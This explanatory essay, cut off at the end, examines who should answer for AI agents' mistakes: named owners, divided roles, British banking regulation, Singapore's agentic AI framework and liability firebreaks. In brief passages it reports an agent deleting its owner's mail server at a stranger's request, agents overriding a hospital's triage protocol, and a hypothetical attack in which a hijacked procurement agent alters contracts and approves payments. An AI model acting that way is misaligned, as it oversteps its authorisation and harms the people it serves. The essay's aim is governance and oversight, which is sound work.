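# Named Owners and Distributed Responsibility for AI Agents

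## AI agents, owners and the kinds of responsibility

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that works in a loop: it plans a step, acts through tools such as email, databases or payment systems, observes the result and repeats. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents, and an agent's mistakes can cost outsiders money or harm them more seriously. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say that an identifiable person should answer for each agent. They propose linking every agent's identifier to a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour. Other writers doubt that one person can carry this responsibility, or that an organisation always has a suitable person to name. The disagreement is partly substantive and partly due to the words "agent" and "responsible",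 which each have several meanings.

### One payment, four agents

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers. On Thursday an accounts clerk asks it to clear the week's invoices. The copy of the agent that starts in order to handle her request is an *instance*. If a colleague makes a similar request a minute later, a second instance of the same design starts, with its own instructions and records. The clerk's instance splits the job among three *sub-agents*: one reads the invoices, one matches them to purchase orders, and one looks up bank details and releases the money. The payments sub-agent sends €40,000 owed to a haulage firm to a different company with nearly the same name. Ten minutes later all four agents have finished and shut down, so none of them is running when the haulier phones on Tuesday.

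The agents' *principal* is the person or organisation on whose authority they act. Here that is the clerk and, ultimately, the wholesaler. The *delegation chain* is the route the task takes, from wholesaler to clerk to her instance to the payments sub-agent, and permissions pass along it with the task. Real chains can involve several companies. Srinivasan (2026), on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, describes a primary agent that passes subtasks to specialised agents, often made by different companies, and argues that the emerging liability rules still assume a single agent.

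Researchers disagree about whether responsibility also passes down the chain. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) define delegation to include a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as well as the division of a task, whether the recipient is a human or an AI. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) argue that an AI system can have tasks but no duties, because no legal system treats it as a person and because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. If they are right, the task reaches the payments sub-agent while the duty stays with the last human or organisation above it, however many sub-agents follow. The legal half of their argument is hard to dispute at present, but the moral half rests on weaker support, a view of agency that they describe as dominant among philosophers.

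### What counts as one agent

To name an owner for each agent, someone must be able to count the agents. The wholesaler has one agent design, with four agents running on Thursday afternoon and none by the evening. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers counting by model type, by instance or by shared goals, and finds that general principles are hard to establish. It prefers to count coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, but these are very difficult to find in a swarm. The paper also describes a hypothetical agent that persists while its model weights, standing instructions and conversational context all change. An owner who accepted responsibility for such an agent in January might be responsible for a rather different system by June.

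Copying causes a more mundane difficulty. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) points out that anyone who copies an agent's directory to two servers gets two agents with the same identifier, so the identifier alone cannot show which of them acted. Short-lived agents cause another difficulty. The planners and workers that *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes exist briefly, but their actions have lasting effects, so the haulier's money is still missing after the sub-agent has gone. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) warns that giving every short-lived instance a permanent identity adds complexity and creates privacy and management problems. It instead proposes separating the logical agent, meaning the lasting design and its identity, from whatever is running at the moment.

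This separation makes the counting manageable, at least inside one company. The wholesaler registers its payments agent once, puts a person's name against it, and logs every instance underneath. *Authorization Architectures* lists what a useful record of an instance contains:

- the instance itself and its operator
- the human or process that authorised it
- its tools, the scope of its delegated authority and the period for which that authority runs
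- the evidence an investigator would need to reconstruct its actions

A company can list a named owner for each agent in a register, even if agents are copied or run only briefly, and one person can be the named owner in ten thousand records. The register gets harder to keep when sub-agents belong to other firms.

Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of industry representatives in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connected agents to one another by design. Coding tools were the main exception, since they start worker agents in parallel. In many customer-facing systems, only one agent was active at a time.

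### Five meanings of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated the senses of "responsible" with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain had charge of his passengers' safety. He drank every night and lost the ship with everyone else aboard, the courts held him liable, and he is morally to blame for the deaths. All of it lands on one man, and so a single word does well enough. (The captain himself held the winter storms responsible, which is good English too: a storm can cause a wreck, though nobody can sue it.)

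Porter and colleagues adapt Hart's scheme to AI and distinguish causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. For agents, it helps to split role responsibility into doing a job and owing others an explanation for it, since software is capable only of the first.

Further details of the case of the haulier's money show how different parties can be responsible in different senses. The vendor that built the agent had recently shipped an update that, despite ordinary testing, loosened the matching of company names. A systems administrator at the wholesaler had seen warnings about near matches and, to clear a backlog, switched off the check that would have held such payments. The register lists the head of finance as the agent's owner, though she or he knew about neither the update nor the disabled check.

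| Sense of "responsible" | Question it answers | Party in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Who or what carried out the work? | The payments sub-agent |
| Answering for it | Who must explain the outcome and see to the repair? | The head of finance |
| Having caused it | Whose act or omission contributed? | The vendor, through its update |
| Owing compensation | Who must pay? | The wholesaler |
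| Deserving blame | Who knew enough and could have acted otherwise? | The administrator |

The causal row oversimplifies. Porter and colleagues ask only whether something was *a* cause, and they suggest a test that lawyers call NESS, under which a factor counts if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. The vendor's update, the switched-off check and the clerk's request all pass, though nobody would blame the clerk for her request. It therefore takes much less to cause a harm than to deserve blame for it. Porter and colleagues also treat a causal contribution as a condition of legal liability, but *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without one, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake.

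Ignorance alone does not excuse the head of finance either. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that an executive can be blamed for a subordinate's mistake if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if she could not have foreseen that particular one. If the head of finance had been pressing the administrator for weeks to cut the backlog, she would deserve some of the blame.

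An organisation can settle some rows of the table in advance, but not others. It can decide today who will answer for the payments agent. Law and contracts largely fix who pays. Cause and blame depend on what people actually did and knew, and listing an owner in a register doesn't change either. So a rule that every agent must have a named owner settles only who answers for it. If people assume the named owner is also to blame, the owner becomes what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

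### Who authorised it, and what went wrong

After a failure, an investigator needs to find out who authorised the agent's action (*principal attribution*) and which agent, person or step produced the outcome (*causal attribution*). Either can succeed while the other fails. The wholesaler's logs might tie the payment to the clerk's request but contain nothing about the name matching. Or an engineer might find the matching fault but be unable to tell whose request set off the payment, because the whole department shares one login.

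Reid and colleagues describe three ways in which causal attribution can fail. The record may have gaps, or it may be complete but so tangled that the decisive step is hard to pick out. Better record-keeping helps with both. In the third case, *diffuse causation*, harm arises from many individually reasonable actions, none of which is decisive.

In a variation of the story, the wholesaler runs three agents for three teams. On Friday morning the treasury agent moves idle cash into a savings account with a better rate, and the purchasing agent pays several suppliers early to collect their discounts. At noon the payroll agent releases the month's wages, the account runs out of money, and forty people go unpaid. Each agent acted sensibly on the information it had and stayed within its permissions. Reid and colleagues conclude that in such a case one can attribute the harm only to the participating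 agents together. That is true of Friday's actions, but an investigator could still ask who let three agents draw on one account with no shared limit, and the answer may well be a specific person.

### The problem of many hands

The difficulty is much older than AI agents. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Dennis Thompson called it the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson thought the usual remedies, which place responsibility on the hierarchy or the collective, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

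In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing. She listed it as one of four barriers to accountability, along with accepting bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without being liable for it. Organisations write most software and assemble it from parts made by different people, so many people contribute to the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the Therac-25 as the classic case. Over two years in the 1980s, this radiation therapy machine massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. Contributing factors included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. The investigators Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found it hard to blame any single person, though many of those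 involved could have acted differently.

Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart use a stricter definition, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* sets out. They hold that the problem arises only when it is reasonable to hold the collective morally responsible but unreasonable to hold any individual member morally responsible. Thompson believes that a determined inquiry can trace individual responsibility much further than people usually suppose, and the Therac-25 case seems to support this. But where the stricter definition applies, a longer inquiry will not help, because there is no responsible individual to find.

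According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), the chain of command in a human organisation limits damage by determining who is ultimately responsible. Among AI agents, the agent that delegates work has nominal authority but sees little of how its sub-agents reach their results, while each sub-agent controls an operation without the wider context. Similarly, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), when agents trigger one another, responsibility spreads across owners, users and system designers.

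*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes furthest. Every accountability framework, on its account, assumes that a consequential outcome has at least one identifiable party with enough causal involvement and enough knowledge to bear meaningful responsibility. The paper proves, within a formal model of people and agents acting together, that this assumption must fail once the agents' autonomy passes a computable threshold. One of its illustrations is a group of agents that reallocates a hospital's ventilators against the physicians' triage protocol. The theorem bears on cause and knowledge, the ingredients of blame. It does not stop the hospital from appointing a physician to explain what the agents did and to get the system fixed. Whether such an appointment is worth much, when the physician had no hand in the decision, is a fair question, and it divides the three main positions on who should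 answer for agents:

- **A named owner.** Each agent should have one identified human who answers for it.
- **Defined roles.** Several role holders, at the developer, the deployer and the user, should each answer for a stated part, under fixed rules for handing over work and for passing decisions upward.
- **The organisation.** The body that puts the agent to work should answer for it as a whole, whichever employee did what.

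These kinds of responsibility can be combined. The wholesaler can pay the haulier, while its head of finance explains what happened and the administrator answers for the payment checks. Reid and colleagues ask for both a named owner and accountability attached to roles settled beforehand, such as approval authorities and control owners. Thompson objects to holding only individuals or only organisations responsible. He proposes that an organisation appoint particular people to new posts to oversee its structure and change it or recommend changes, so that after the next failure everyone knows who had that duty. He concedes the irony that his remedy for the problem of many hands adds more hands.

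## The case for one named human owner per agent

When the haulier phones on Tuesday about its missing €40,000, someone at the wholesaler has to find out what happened, stop the agent from repeating the mistake and get the money back. Supporters of named ownership want the wholesaler to choose that person before the agent makes its first payment. They can accept that the vendor, the administrator and others all contributed to the mistake. But they argue that when many people contribute, each can leave it to the others to notice and repair the damage, so one person should have a duty to do both.

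### Why one person

NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes analysis and sells training on the accounts that software uses to log in, argues for named owners in a 2026 article based on a blog post by the security vendor SPHERE. It says that without a named owner, decisions about an agent spread across platform teams, developers and operations staff. It wants requests to review an agent's access to go directly to the owner rather than to a shared mailbox, where several departments can read the same warning and each assume that another has dealt with it.

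This kind of delay is expensive during an incident, because the payments agent could send dozens more transfers while finance, IT and purchasing discuss who may switch it off. An owner with standing authority can switch it off without waiting for them to agree. But this only justifies having one person in charge at any given moment, and the head of finance can't always be available. A rota of duty officers would work equally well.

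The case is stronger on permissions, which often remain in place after the reason for granting them has gone. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, May 2026 guidance from six cyber security agencies, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to a company's finance systems, email and contracts. The company checks those permissions only at launch, and other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses gains the agent's access and can alter contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. Someone should have asked, after a few months, whether the agent still needed all that access. A committee could also ask this, but someone would have to put the question on its agenda.

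Supporters also expect people to take more care when a failure will be traced to them by name. British banks have been trying this approach with their executives since 2016.

### The owner's job, from approval to retirement

Before the payments agent had a login, the wholesaler's head of finance would restrict it to paying registered suppliers against matched invoices, up to a limit. NHI Mgmt Group wants agents to receive no credentials until they have a named owner. The head of finance would then request the access the agent needs and give a business reason. In Microsoft's system, such a request goes to a designated approver, and permissions are bundled into packages that can have an expiry date.

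Once the agent is running, the head of finance reviews its behaviour and answers alerts. Monitoring software can show that the agent made forty payments overnight, but somebody who knows the business has to judge whether they indicate an attack or normal end-of-quarter activity. Microsoft assigns this judgement to the person accountable for the agent, who may then authorise a suspension or a change of permissions. The head of finance hands the agent to a successor when she changes jobs, or retires it when the company no longer needs it. If she retires it, the record should show who approved the shutdown and which permissions the company withdrew.

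Neither NHI Mgmt Group nor Microsoft lists approving a vendor's updates among the accountable person's many duties, though an update was part of the problem in the haulier's case.

### Orphaned agents

An orphaned agent keeps running, or keeps its access, after its owner or the agent that started it has gone. This can happen even when no one is especially careless. Suppose an analyst at the wholesaler builds an agent in February to reconcile supplier statements, gives it access to the bank feed, and leaves in June. The personnel department closes her account, but the agent logs in under its own identity, so it keeps running every night and sending reports to an address that nobody reads. By December no one knows what it is for, so no one dares to switch it off. Microsoft also warns about dormant agents, which no longer do anything but still have access long after their purpose has ended.

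With an owner on record, someone can search the register for the analyst's name when she leaves and reassign her agents. Microsoft automates this in Entra Agent ID, its service for giving agents identities and controlling their access. When the accountable person leaves the organisation, the service transfers the agent to that person's manager. When an agent's access is about to expire, the agent loses it unless someone asks for an extension. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a third-party log of changes to the product's documentation, also lists a trial policy that notifies owners after an agent has been inactive for 60 days, disables the agent's identity after 90 and deletes it after 455.

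These measures catch different orphaned agents. The inactivity policy would miss the analyst's agent because it runs every night. An expiry date would catch it, unless the manager who inherited the agent renewed its access without knowing what it did. Automatic transfer guarantees that the record names an owner, but it doesn't give the new owner the analyst's knowledge of the agent. A manager whose team has built sixty agents may also inherit many of them.

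Sub-agents are harder to assign to a named owner because, as the six agencies warn, agents may start them in ways that operators cannot always see. A better remedy for these is the one recommended by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which is to compare the register regularly with the agents actually running and deny access to any agent missing from it.

Nobody seems to have published an independent count of how many deployed agents have a recorded owner. The available figures come from industry surveys that measure other things. In the *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey*, cited by NHI Mgmt Group, 92% of organisations agreed that governing AI agents was critical to security, and 44% had a policy for doing so. In a study by Microsoft, which sells products meant to address the problem, 80% of leaders said their use of agents had grown over the past year. Neither survey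 shows how common ownerless agents are, since a company can have either a policy or recorded owners without the other.

### Who asks for a named owner

NHI Mgmt Group asks for one accountable human on every agent's record. The six agencies, from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warn that when several agents jointly approve a payment, fragmented logs can make it hard to assign responsibility for a mistake. They advise operators to "clearly assign responsibility and accountability for errors or adverse outcomes", and their policy advice is to "define legal accountability and risk ownership", but they don't ask for one named human per agent. A company could follow their guidance by assigning the duty to a post or a department, so the guidance supports assigned accountability but only loosely supports named ownership.

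Microsoft is stricter, though its terms can be confusing. In Entra Agent ID, an "owner" is a technical administrator, while the person who answers for an agent's purpose and access is its "sponsor". Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* calls the sponsor requirement "not optional". The table combines Microsoft's rules with a September 2026 correction, recorded in *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which removed the sponsor's power to switch an agent back on.

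| | Sponsor | Owner, in Microsoft's sense |
|---|---|---|
| Does each agent identity need one? | Yes, at least one | No |
| Who may hold the post? | People and some kinds of group | People and software accounts, but not groups |
| Can they disable the agent? | Yes | Yes |
| Can they re-enable it? | No | Yes |
| Can they change its settings and credentials? | No | Yes |

So a team may fill the accountable role. Every member of a sponsoring group has the sponsor's rights, and an agent may have up to 100 sponsors, including up to five groups. Since May 2026, the only groups Microsoft has accepted as new sponsors are Microsoft 365 groups and groups with dynamic membership, which update themselves as people join and leave (Microsoft, 2026). Group sponsorship makes succession easy because the agent still has a sponsor when one person resigns. It also brings back the problem of the shared mailbox,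 since when thirty people have an equal right to stop an agent, each can leave it to the others.

When a sponsor is a single person, it may be whoever built the agent. If a user creates an agent without naming a sponsor, Microsoft's system makes that user the sponsor. Microsoft exempts administrators from this default to avoid overburdening them. An agent also doesn't always get its own sponsor. In Foundry, Microsoft's tool for building agents, all unpublished agents in a project share one identity, and an agent gets its own only when it is published.

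### The precedent in British banking

The most developed scheme for assigning responsibilities to named people is the United Kingdom's Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of British banks and insurers, recounts its history in *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). In 2013 a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided accountability for failures around the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making". It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The regime began with banks in March 2016. Regulators extended it fully to insurers in December 2018 and to most other financial firms a year later.

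Each of a firm's most senior decision-makers holds one or more defined functions, such as chief finance or chief operations, and until now has needed a regulator's approval before taking them on. Each has a statement of responsibilities, which lists the duties that person answers for. The firm also keeps a map of its management structure and must assign certain prescribed responsibilities, such as outsourcing, to someone on the senior team. The chief of operations would probably answer for an agent that paid a bank's invoices, because that role covers internal operations and technology.

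These managers must take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under control, including when they delegate. The regulator may consider the size and complexity of the firm and whether the manager arranged, managed and monitored the delegation properly. It also considers how long the manager had been in the job and how much time there was to act, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026). A chief of operations who had set sensible limits for an agent, put a competent person in charge of it and read the reports could therefore lose €40,000 to a name-matching fault without breaching the duty. A chief who had never asked what the agent was doing would have a much weaker defence.

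#### Did it change behaviour?

In early 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority sent a voluntary survey to a cross-section of 140 firms, and 120 replied. It also surveyed its own supervisors, interviewed practitioners and advisers, and reviewed regulatory data. Of the senior managers who responded, 94% said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, as did 96% of the teams that administered it. About 70% of supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

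Lindsay Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, pointed out that the sample covered less than a tenth of some 1,500 institutions. That seems the smaller weakness, since 120 replies from a balanced sample of 140 is a good return. The bigger weakness is that people were assessing their own work for their own regulator, because half of the questionnaire went to the senior manager who oversaw the regime's introduction and the other half to the team that carried it out. The regulator advises caution in reading the results.

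It also cites independent surveys by the Banking Standards Board, in which bank employees said whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed that they did rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The rise fits the claim that naming people makes them more careful, but the surveys covered a wider population over those years and had no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

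Two less prominent results matter more for agents. First, 94% of firms reported better handovers between senior staff, the highest score among eleven areas of management. This matters because agents become orphaned through poor handovers. Second, half of the firms said the industry had become more risk-averse. Some extra caution about letting software release payments would be welcome, but an owner might also refuse a useful agent just to protect their own record.

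Punishment was rare, so it can explain only part of any change. Between January 2016 and late 2020, the Prudential Regulation Authority opened investigations into 26 individuals, and the cases it brought mainly concerned breaches of older standards. Over about four and a half years, firms notified it of 16 conduct-rule cases involving senior managers, which it called a modest number given roughly 7,850 senior posts. It had never formally rejected a candidate, though firms withdrew 98 applications in the year to September 2020. The regulator describes the regime as primarily a supervisory tool and says that when supervisors find a problem, they ask which senior manager is going to fix it. A company could do the same for its agents without any power to fine people.

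#### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The government plans to cut the regime's paperwork while keeping the named managers. It and the regulators want to halve the administrative burden, and it opened a consultation in July 2025. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), published in April, reports 58 responses and sets out the plans. Legislation would remove the certification of staff below senior level from statute and let firms fill some senior posts by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. It would also repeal the detailed statutory rules on statements of responsibilities, leaving regulators to write their own. The government has promised a bill when parliamentary time allows.

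Some changes needed no new law and took effect on 24 April 2026. Firms may now submit updated statements of responsibilities within a six-month window instead of after each change. A firm that unexpectedly loses a senior manager now has twelve weeks to apply for approval of a replacement; previously, it had to obtain approval in that time. Anyone covering the post in the meantime must follow the conduct rules for senior managers. Several firms asked for 24 to 26 weeks, but the Prudential Regulation Authority refused, partly because unfilled posts could leave gaps in accountability. An agent can do a great deal in twelve weeks, so the interim cover rule would matter even more for a register of agents than it does for a bank.

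#### A senior name or a close one

The regime is good evidence for naming people but weaker evidence for naming one per agent, because it puts a few powerful people in charge of broad areas. When algorithmic trading raised new risks, the regulator issued guidance on what senior managers should do about them, and in its evaluation it favoured using existing responsibilities wherever possible over adding new ones. On that model, the wholesaler's head of finance would answer for every agent in her department. The person who built the agent, who is Entra's default sponsor, may know it far better but have far less authority. Some respondents to HM Treasury also feared that cutting the number of senior functions too far would put disproportionate responsibility on the people left.

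### When the name is a formality

Sceptics object that writing a name in a register changes nothing, and the experience of British banks gives them some support. Banks have had to certify each year that staff below senior level in risky roles are fit for their jobs. Large firms told HM Treasury that this meant thousands of assessments without clear added value, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. A sponsor with three hundred agents to renew could easily treat renewal the same way, approving each one because last year's sponsor did.

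Supporters of named ownership largely accept the point but reply that such a person isn't an owner in their sense. NHI Mgmt Group says ownership "is not real governance" if the person on the record cannot influence the agent's access or its operating rules. To meet that test, the head of finance must be able to restrict what the payments agent may do, and to stop it, without asking the administrator who switched off the check.

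Microsoft's sponsor role meets part of the test. A sponsor can disable an agent at once and can let its access lapse, but needs someone else to change its settings or turn it back on. That division makes sense in an emergency, because wrongly stopping an agent usually does less harm than wrongly restarting it. But the sponsor can't correct the agent, and the technical owner, who could, is optional. NHI Mgmt Group asks for a "business and technical accountable party", and in many companies no one person is both. For example, the head of finance knows which suppliers are genuine, while an engineer knows how the agent matches their names.

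A company that takes the reply seriously will therefore often need two people for each agent, with one of them designated to answer for it. Even then, their power doesn't extend beyond the company. Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system: those where one organisation governs every agent, those that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no common authority. An organisation can control the whole system unilaterally only in the first kind. In the other two, the head of finance can stop her own agent, but not the supplier's agent that keeps sending it invoices.

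## The case for dividing responsibility among defined roles

The head of finance could have stopped the payments agent on Thursday, but she knew of no reason to. The vendor knew it had shipped an update, and the administrator knew the check on near matches was off. Supporters of divided responsibility think this is typical. They argue that the people who know about an agent's faults and the people who can correct them already work in different departments and companies, so each should answer for the part they can affect.

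### Who knows what, and who can act on it

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) traces an agent along its supply chain. The developer of the underlying model knows its limitations and how it tends to fail, but not what customers will do with it. An integrator, often a smaller and less technically capable firm, adapts the model to a particular trade. The company that uses the agent understands its own business best, and therefore how much harm a mistake would do, but it may never hear about weaknesses that others found earlier.

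It could ask its suppliers, but it wouldn't learn about every risk that way. Suppliers keep some information confidential for commercial reasons, though a contract might require them to share it. A supplier may also be unaware that it has created a risk, as the vendor probably was when its update loosened the name matching. And some risks come from the way different firms' products interact, so nobody can see them until the agent is in use.

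Reed and colleagues would therefore divide responsibility according to each party's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. The company using the agent would remain primarily responsible, but regulators would also examine the firms behind the agent. Microsoft funded the research, whose conclusion would bring suppliers like Microsoft further into regulation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes similar criteria for automated research and calls for every autonomous system to have a "responsibility map". It argues that blaming the scientist who gave final approval for all of a system's actions is too simple.

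Dividing duties by what each party knows gives parties a reason to know less. Reed and colleagues themselves point out that a firm that monitors its agents closely produces evidence against itself, while one that barely monitors them can plausibly say it didn't know. A fair division has to count what a party should have foreseen, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* does, and give someone the duty to monitor the agents.

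Control is easier to test. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a person controls an outcome only with the authority to halt an action, access to the relevant information, tools to change the action and time to intervene. If someone lacks any of these, the company should move the responsibility to a role that has them. The head of finance had the authority, but she couldn't see how the agent matched names, and the whole job took ten minutes. The administrator could see the warnings and change the settings. By this test, the administrator should answer for keeping the check switched on, and the head of finance for deciding whether anyone may switch it off.

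Naming an agent's owner may not show who was most responsible for the harm it caused. *Agents of Chaos* describes a real incident in which an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server because someone else asked it to, without the owner's knowledge or consent. The person who gave the instruction and whoever allowed the agent to obey strangers both had more to do with the loss than the owner did.

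### What makes it a chain

In *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner*, Minard and Mellendorf (2026) argue that AI risk can't have a single owner, but they are just as critical of simply declaring that everyone is accountable. They work for Crowe, a consultancy that sells advice on the subject. They quote a complaint from a webinar with financial services leaders: "We have an AI committee, but no one wants to sign off on risk." They write that when an AI system fails, the cause is usually a handover that everyone assumed someone else was looking after, so they want companies to assign the handovers as well as the work.

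A chain of responsibility needs to meet four conditions:

1. Every duty belongs to a post, and someone holds that post today.
2. Whoever takes over a duty, or receives a changed system, acknowledges it.
3. If the holder is absent, unsure or lacks the authority, a rule fixed beforehand determines who decides next and what the agent does in the meantime.
4. Someone checks the whole arrangement, including the points where one person's duty ends and another's begins.

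The wholesaler failed at least three of them. Nobody at the wholesaler accepted the vendor's update before it went live. The administrator had no rule on whom to ask before switching off a check to clear a backlog. And nobody considered the two changes together, although the combination caused the harm. The check would have held the payment if it had been on, and the agent would probably have found the right company with the old matching.

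Deciding who can stop an agent takes particular care. Minard and Mellendorf call governance "theater" if nobody can stop a system, but nothing gets done if everybody can. They would settle in advance who can stop what, and which events, such as a privacy incident or a measured decline in performance, should trigger a stop. Similar rules divide authority over a flight among pilots, dispatchers and controllers, and authority at a nuclear plant between licence holders and shift staff.

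### Singapore's framework

The most detailed government guidance on dividing these duties is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The government launched it at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as guidance for organisations, with humans ultimately accountable. The current version dates from May, with further changes in June, and incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies.

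Inside an organisation, IMDA suggests dividing duties among four groups:

| Group | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Senior decision-makers | Set the permitted uses, the limits on data access and the escalation process |
| Product teams | Design, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it |
| Cybersecurity teams | Set minimum protections and regularly try to break them |
| Users | Follow the usage policies, attend training and report faults promptly |

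IMDA offers this as an illustration, since companies differ. It assigns duties to teams, which is less than the first condition requires, so a company still has to decide who in each team will respond when someone calls.

The accounting firm PwC's Singapore office did something close to that for a system of three agents that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the system serves a proper business need and remains accountable for its responsible use and for human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls. The office's AI Factory builds the system, watches for changes to the underlying model and manages updates. PwC thus divided the work and still kept an owner, but this is an easy case because specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

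Outside the organisation, IMDA's chain includes model developers, platform providers, toolmakers and the firms that assemble the agent. IMDA advises companies to use contracts to settle obligations on matters such as security, performance and data protection, and to ask vendors for disclosures and for logs of what their agents do. A small wholesaler buying on a large vendor's standard terms may get none of this. In that case, IMDA suggests looking for another product, building one in-house or giving the agent less access. For a small customer, limiting access may be the only realistic choice.

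#### Tying an agent to someone

IMDA wants each agent to have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. The record should also show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. As a rule of thumb, users shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

This is looser than a rule requiring one named human. A department has the same advantage and drawback as a group sponsor in Microsoft's system. A link to a supervising agent is useful only if the records eventually lead to someone who can answer for what happened. In the wholesaler's case, an investigator would trace the payments sub-agent to the clerk's instance, and then to the clerk.

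#### Approvals and checks

IMDA advises companies to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments, and to have the system refuse an action by default if supervisors can't be reached. This is a good escalation rule because it determines what the agent does while people are trying to reach a supervisor. Users should also have a human contact to alert when an agent malfunctions.

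IMDA also recommends checking the people who approve an agent's requests. If they almost never overrule the agent, or approve its requests within seconds, they may be rubber-stamping. The agent may also be very good, so these figures are only a reason to look more closely. Companies should also review changes, including model updates and changes to an agent's tools. This review could have caught the vendor's update, and also the disabled check if the wholesaler treated switching off a safeguard as a change.

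### Looking for faults in the roles

Philippa Ryan Conmy and colleagues at the University of York developed a way to test such an allocation before anything goes wrong. Their paper, *What's my role?*, concerns safety-critical AI, such as driverless cars and medical software. The method is built from statements that an actor (a person, an institution or an AI system) is responsible for an occurrence (a decision, an action or an omission).

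A group of specialists first lists the people and systems involved in day-to-day operation, along with what they produce and use. The group then works backwards to those who supplied the data, tools and software, and draws the connections in a diagram. Finally, it goes through the diagram with a set of prompts to check whether each task might be missing, late, badly done, duplicated, assigned to the wrong actor, or assigned to one that is already overloaded.

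The York researchers tried this on a tool they were building for doctors who treat type 2 diabetes. The tool predicts whether a patient has a high or low risk of a related condition, or of an event such as a heart attack, within six months. The doctor sees the prediction during a consultation and can disregard it.

The analysis immediately showed that nobody had the task of checking the software used to build the tool, which came from several outside suppliers. A bug in that software could pass unnoticed into the predictions. The training data had a similar problem, because unknown staff at many clinics had maintained the records over many years and nobody could trace a missing value to a particular person. The researchers gave the AI developer the job of checking the data and compensating where possible. They also found that there was no established body of good practice for AI in medical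 devices, and that nobody in their diagram had the task of writing one.

Filling the gaps exposed a more troubling fault, because the remedies for wrong or confusing predictions repeatedly relied on the doctor to talk to the patient, study the tool's explanation and use clinical expertise. Each remedy is sensible, but together they could overload the doctor and lengthen consultations. They also make the doctor the last defence against other people's mistakes, which the paper calls a "liability sink". An allocation can therefore assign every duty to someone and still be a bad one, because duties tend to fall to whoever is nearest to the harm.

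The same prompts would turn up several possible faults at the wholesaler:

| Prompt | Possible fault with the payments agent |
|---|---|
| Missing | Nobody tests the vendor's updates before they go live |
| Wrong actor | A systems administrator decides which suspicious payments to hold |
| Duplicated | Finance and IT both receive the warnings, and each leaves them to the other |
| Overloaded | One person must clear more warnings than they can read |
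| Late | The warning arrives after the money has gone |

The method has had little testing. The York researchers rely mainly on expert and peer review, and they note that a stronger test would be whether their diagram had predicted the causes of a real incident. They also accept that no diagram can include every decision that affects safety.

### Liability firebreaks

Diagrams work best when one organisation can see the whole system. Tomašev and colleagues consider longer chains, in which agents hire other agents and the person who set the task can't reasonably be expected to audit the fifth one along. To prevent what they call an accountability vacuum, they propose *liability firebreaks*, which are points fixed by contract beforehand. At a firebreak an agent must do one of two things:

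- take on full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user against the failures of sub-agents
- halt and ask the human principal for fresh authority

Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing agent hires a freight company's agent, which then tries to pass the paperwork for customs to a third firm's agent. At the firebreak, either the freight company accepts liability for what the third firm's agent does, or the job stops until someone at the wholesaler approves the new arrangement. The rules would be stricter for irreversible tasks, such as financial trades, than for drafting an email.

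The liability is meant to be "non-transitive". Elsewhere in the paper, a company that pays for a subcontractor's failure can seek recourse from that subcontractor under their own agreement. So the term presumably means the wholesaler only has to claim against the freight company, whoever bears the cost in the end.

#### Who would pay

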